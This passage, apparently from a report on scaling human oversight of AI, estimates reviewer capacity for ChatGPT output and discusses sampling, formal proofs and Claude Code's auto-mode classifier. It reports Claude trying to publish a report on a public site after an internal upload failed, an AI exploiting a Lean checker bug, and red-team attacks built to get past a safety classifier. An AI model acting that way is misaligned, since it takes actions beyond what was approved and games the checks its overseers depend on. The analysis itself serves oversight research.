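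AI both writes and reviews many of the diffs that RADAR approves, so the reviewing AI may miss the same mistakes that the writing AI makes. The risk score, the fixed rules and the record of past incidents give some protection because they don't depend on a language model's reading of the code. They're weakest against a new kind of fault in a change that looks routine and harmless.

How much a company should delegate also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a solo developer with no users has different problems from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can reasonably merge a lot of code unread and fix whatever breaks.

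### Rewrites too large for one person to read

In some projects, choosing which pull requests to read is no longer enough to make review manageable. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving it to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

If the new version was about as long as the old one, one person would have had to read roughly 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, to finish within those 11 days. Nobody can check code carefully at that speed. One supervisor could have read selected parts closely but would have had to rely on tests and other automated checks for most of the program.

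A rewrite suits this approach unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. An engineer can run both versions on the same input and investigate any difference. Tests that check only a program's behaviour will work on both versions, and people wrote many such tests before AI could have influenced them. Reviewers can then focus on the places where the two versions disagree and the parts where a mistake would be especially harmful.

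GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent took longer and left more time to read the code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), GitHub produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

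That is more than 10,000 lines per working day. Ten people, each reading about 175 lines an hour, would have had to spend six hours a day for the entire project to read it all. Reading the code would have taken far more human work than producing it.

Tests miss whatever nobody thought to test. A new version of a program can give the same answers as the old one on every test and still contain a security flaw that appears only when someone attacks it, or code too tangled for anyone to repair later. Matching the old program's behaviour also means keeping its bugs, unless somebody notices and decides to fix them.

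New features are even harder to check this way because there is no earlier version to compare them with. Someone first has to decide what the feature should do and turn that decision into tests. If an agent writes both the feature and its tests, the same misunderstanding of the request can end up in both. For example, the agent might apply a discount before tax when the company wanted it after tax, and then write a test that expects the wrong price. The test would pass, and only a person who knew what the company wanted would see the mistake.

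## How much AI output can people check? A worked estimate

A rough calculation shows how many people it would take to read everything a large AI service produces, and how much triage, sampling and automated checks reduce that number. The calculation uses ChatGPT because OpenAI has published a daily message count. Most of the other inputs are assumptions, which readers with better figures can replace.

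| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 3 billion | Measured (OpenAI's count, August 2025) |
| Replies per message | 1 | Assumed |
| Time per read | 30 seconds | Assumed, slightly longer than Facebook's Phoenix moderators took |
| Productive hours per reviewer | 5 a day | Assumed |
| Share of replies that software passes to people | 0.1% | Assumed |
| Reviewer time lost to coordination | 20% | Assumed |
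| Reads per item | 1.2 | Assumed (one item in five gets a second read) |

### Reading every reply

The message count covers all ChatGPT plans, according to CNBC's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). The count seems to be the latest official total. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers use up to September 2026 but gives shares and rankings instead of totals.

Reading 3 billion replies at 30 seconds each takes 25 million hours. That is a day's work for 5 million reviewers, 125 times as many people as TikTok had working in trust and safety in 2024.

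The number is probably higher now. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), up from about 700 million at the time of the message count. If each person still sends as many messages, the total is about 5.1 billion a day, which would take 8.6 million reviewers. Messages per person may have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first, but many of the 500 million additional users joined recently and may still be sending fewer.

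Thirty seconds is also a short time for a review. A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute can read 120 words in that time, and many replies are longer. Checking whether a reply is true takes longer than reading it.

Chat is only part of what OpenAI's models produce. Other companies' software uses the models through programming interfaces, which handle more than 15 billion tokens a minute, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI*. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 16 trillion words a day. Reading them all would take 225 million people. Much of that text is input, and programs often send the same input many times. If only a tenth is new output, reading it would still take more than 22 million people.

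Better coordination can't make full reading possible, because the figure of 5 million already assumes that reviewers lose no time to it.

### Triage and the capacity formula

If software screens the 3 billion replies and sends 0.1% of them to human reviewers, the reviewers have 3 million to read. Reading each one once takes 25,000 hours, or 5,000 reviewers before overhead. Several social media companies have employed more moderators than that.

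The number of items a team can finish in a day is

N × h × (1 − o) / (t × k)

where N is the number of reviewers, h the productive hours each one works, o the share of those hours lost to coordination, t the time per read and k the reads per item. With 5,000 reviewers, 5 hours and 20% overhead, the team has 20,000 hours for reading. Each item takes 36 seconds of that time (30 × 1.2), so the team finishes 2 million items and leaves a million unread.

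Matching the inflow would take 7,500 reviewers, and a few more to keep the queue from growing whenever volume is above average. If doubling the team to 10,000 also raised overhead from 20% to 30%, capacity would be 3.5 million items instead of 4 million.

Reviewers can only catch what the software sends them. If one reply in 10,000 is bad, ChatGPT produces 300,000 bad replies a day. Suppose the software sends reviewers 80% of them, and reviewers have time to check every item and catch 80% of the bad ones. They would catch 192,000, or 64% of all bad replies. Adding reviewers to that queue would not catch the 60,000 bad replies that the software cleared.

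### Which inputs matter most

A 10% change in any one of volume, reading time or hours changes the number of reviewers needed by roughly 10%, but some inputs could plausibly vary much more than others. The table starts from the 7,500 reviewers needed for 3 million items and changes one input at a time, using ranges based on judgment rather than measurement.

| Input | Favourable value | Reviewers needed | Unfavourable value | Reviewers needed |
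|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share passed to people | 0.01% | 750 | 1% | 75,000 |
| Time per read | 10 seconds | 2,500 | 5 minutes | 75,000 |
| Reads per item | 1 | 6,250 | 3 | 18,750 |
| Messages a day | 2.5 billion | 6,250 | 5.1 billion | about 12,900 |
| Productive hours | 6 | 6,250 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 11,250 |
| Coordination overhead | 10% | about 6,700 | 40% | 10,000 |

The share of outputs passed to people and the time spent reading each one affect the number of reviewers needed far more than the other factors. Removing coordination overhead entirely would reduce that number by 1,500, while increasing reading time from 30 seconds to five minutes would add 67,500.

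These two inputs also tend to move in opposite directions, because better software leaves people with the harder cases. If the software halves the number of items people must check, but each remaining item takes twice as long, the company needs as many reviewers as before.

"Favourable" in the table refers only to workload. A company can quickly cut the share of replies passed to people from 0.1% to 0.01% by raising the software's cutoff, but the software will then approve more of the bad replies.

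### What a random sample can establish

A company can estimate how often its model fails without reading most of the output. Suppose a share p of replies are bad and reviewers read n replies chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no bad reply is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If reviewers find no bad replies, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

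Reviewers miss some of the failures they read, so the limit has to allow for their catch rate, d:

p < 3 / (n × d)

If reviewers who catch 60% of failures read 50,000 replies and find none, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The work takes about 417 hours, which 104 reviewers could do in a day with 20% overhead. The same sample would be enough for 3 million replies or 3 trillion, since the formula doesn't include the total.

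A single confirmed failure raises the limit to about 1 in 6,300. With a false alarm rate of 5%, reviewers would flag about 2,500 sound replies even in a clean sample, and somebody would have to clear them. If that person sometimes clears a real failure by mistake, the true catch rate is below 60%.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows 300,000 bad replies a day. That may be tolerable for clumsy translations, but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon. Suppose a severe failure happens once in 100 million replies, or 30 times a day. A daily sample of 50,000 replies would include a severe failure about every five and a half years, and reviewers with a 60% catch rate would notice one about every nine years. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100 million, they would have to read 500 million replies without finding a failure, which would take more than 800,000 people a full day.

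Sampling more heavily from risky conversations can greatly reduce the number of replies reviewers need to check. If 1% of conversations contained all the severe failures, reviewers could sample only from that 1% and check 5 million replies instead of 500 million. But they would miss any severe failure in a conversation that the software had classed as harmless.

A clean sample is also weak evidence about failures that readers can't recognise. In *Bias in the Loop*, people caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of broken rules. At those catch rates, 50,000 clean reads would put the limit at about 1 in 13,700 for wrong digits and 1 in 5,200 for broken rules. For a security flaw that no reviewer would spot, the catch rate d is zero and the formula gives no limit. The catch rate also has to be measured where failures are as rare as they are in real work.

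Sampling can measure the failure rate, but it doesn't stop the failures. Suppose an update raises the failure rate to 1 in 1,000 and reviewers discover this a day later. By then, users have received 3 million bad replies. A company can withdraw the update, but if the model was running commands on people's computers, some of the damage may be permanent.

Random samples are most useful as a check on triage, provided they are large enough. In the earlier example, the software cleared 60,000 bad replies out of almost 3 billion, or about 1 in 50,000. A daily sample of 50,000 cleared replies would contain one bad reply on average. Reviewers who catch 60% of bad replies would have a 55% chance of finding none on a given day. Over two weeks they should find about eight, enough to show that there is a problem.

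### Computer-checked proofs

People can verify some outputs without reading most of the content, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, someone states a theorem in code, and a program checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms. If the checker works, a person only needs to understand the theorem, not its proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person who read 200 lines an hour for five hours each working day would need about 50 years to read it.

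According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements. Lean checks the whole chain of proofs, so a badly worded intermediate statement could waste the agents' time but couldn't make the final theorem false. People therefore didn't have to review the other 29,500 statements.

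The agents also had trouble coordinating with one another. Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and repeated one another's work. The project's successful attempt used a platform that divides a large theorem into small tasks and records how they fit together.

A proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Sound proofs remain sound despite such a bug, but an AI system rewarded for passing the checker might learn to exploit it. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker makes such an exploit much less likely to succeed.

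Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to state, but many other theorems rest on long formal definitions. A proof checker can't judge whether those definitions match what mathematicians mean, so someone who knows the subject has to.

People also have to decide whether a result is new. When Claude found a result in number theory, it searched 54 papers for earlier versions and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined how the result related to previous work, while a colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version.

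A formal proof can also help an unknown author be taken seriously. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on a Lean proof of Fermat's theorem, at first thought the email about Claude's proof came from a crank, according to TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Experts often have to judge unsolicited work by who sent it because they can't read it all, but when the work includes a formal proof, they can run the checker instead.

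Most AI output has no equivalent of a one-line theorem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) contrasts software, where programs can test the output and errors appear quickly, with law, where a qualified person has to assess it. Long-term plans may have no correct answer to compare against. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a relatively small share. Formal proof could therefore replace very little of the reading in the ChatGPT estimate.

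Narrower automated checks still save reviewers some work. Software can redo a calculation, confirm that a cited document exists or search it for a quotation, but a person has to judge whether the advice is sensible.

### Testing AI-assisted review with seeded items

AI can shorten each read, for example by highlighting the sentence most likely to break a rule. If this cut reading time from 30 seconds to 10, the team of 5,000 could read 6 million items a day instead of 2 million. It might also make reviewers less careful, but an overloaded team could still catch more bad items overall. Without AI, the team reads two-thirds of the 3 million items in the queue. If it reads them in random order and catches 80% of the bad ones it reads, it catches 53% of all the bad items. With AI, it can read everything, so it catches more bad items as long as its catch rate stays above 53%.

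The company can use seeded items to test whether the AI assistant helps reviewers. It gives one randomly chosen group of reviewers the assistant, has another work without it, and runs the AI alone on the same seeds. To reliably tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 90%, it needs about 200 seeded bad items in each group, plus good items to measure false alarms. The seeds should include cases the AI gets wrong, to show whether reviewers notice its mistakes or accept them.

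Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar comparison, but without a group in which people used the AI's advice. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

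The published totals are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. If either could stop a command, the two together would have caught 89.6%, so adding a person would have helped very little. If their errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, which suggests that these commands were harder for people too.

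The gap between people and the classifier is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic was testing its own product. People might catch more in real work, since the testers weren't risking their own code. Anthropic also doesn't give false alarm rates for the experiment, which matter because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100%.

Its data from real use are weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

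An AI reviewer also needs new seeds periodically, because developers can tune it to the old ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that got past Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to get past the classifier, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

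### How many agents one person can supervise

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, a problem that its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because careful readers would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. A test seeded with dangerous commands gives much stronger evidence. Testers rejected about 17% of those commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

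Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

These habits matter more when one person runs several agents. If an agent works for w minutes between requests and each request takes t minutes to judge, one person can supervise at most

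1 + w/t

agents. With a request every ten minutes of work and a minute to judge each one, the limit is 11 agents. The supervisor then has no breaks and gets through 50 requests in 50 minutes, after which testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 95% of dangerous commands. Someone who spends two seconds on each request could supervise 301 agents. The number of agents per person therefore reveals nothing about oversight unless the company also reports the time per decision and the catch rate.

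Asking people less often, and about larger decisions, seems to work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejection doesn't prove that the user read the plan carefully, since they may just want something different, but people evidently do more than click "approve". If each agent presented a plan every two hours and a person took ten minutes to think it over, that person could review plans from at most 13 agents.

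A sound plan can still go wrong when it is carried out. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone who had approved the plan to share the report internally would have had no reason to expect this. Auto mode blocked the action and asked the user what to do. It also returns to manual approvals when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and Claude can't make progress, so people's attention goes to the sessions in trouble. For risky changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

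Reducing permission requests can increase the work of code review. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests. Heavier users may have been more likely to choose the mode, but if it caused even part of that increase, it also gave code reviewers more work.

Some of the largest teams of agents have worked on mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September, OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model needed 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. One person checking the work for all 88 hours without sleep could have spent about 32 seconds on each agent.

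Nobody needed to follow each agent, because the agents' work led to a single proof that mathematicians could examine at the end. If 10,000 agents each handled a different customer's bank account, there would be 10,000 results to check, and a mistake in one would not show up in the others.
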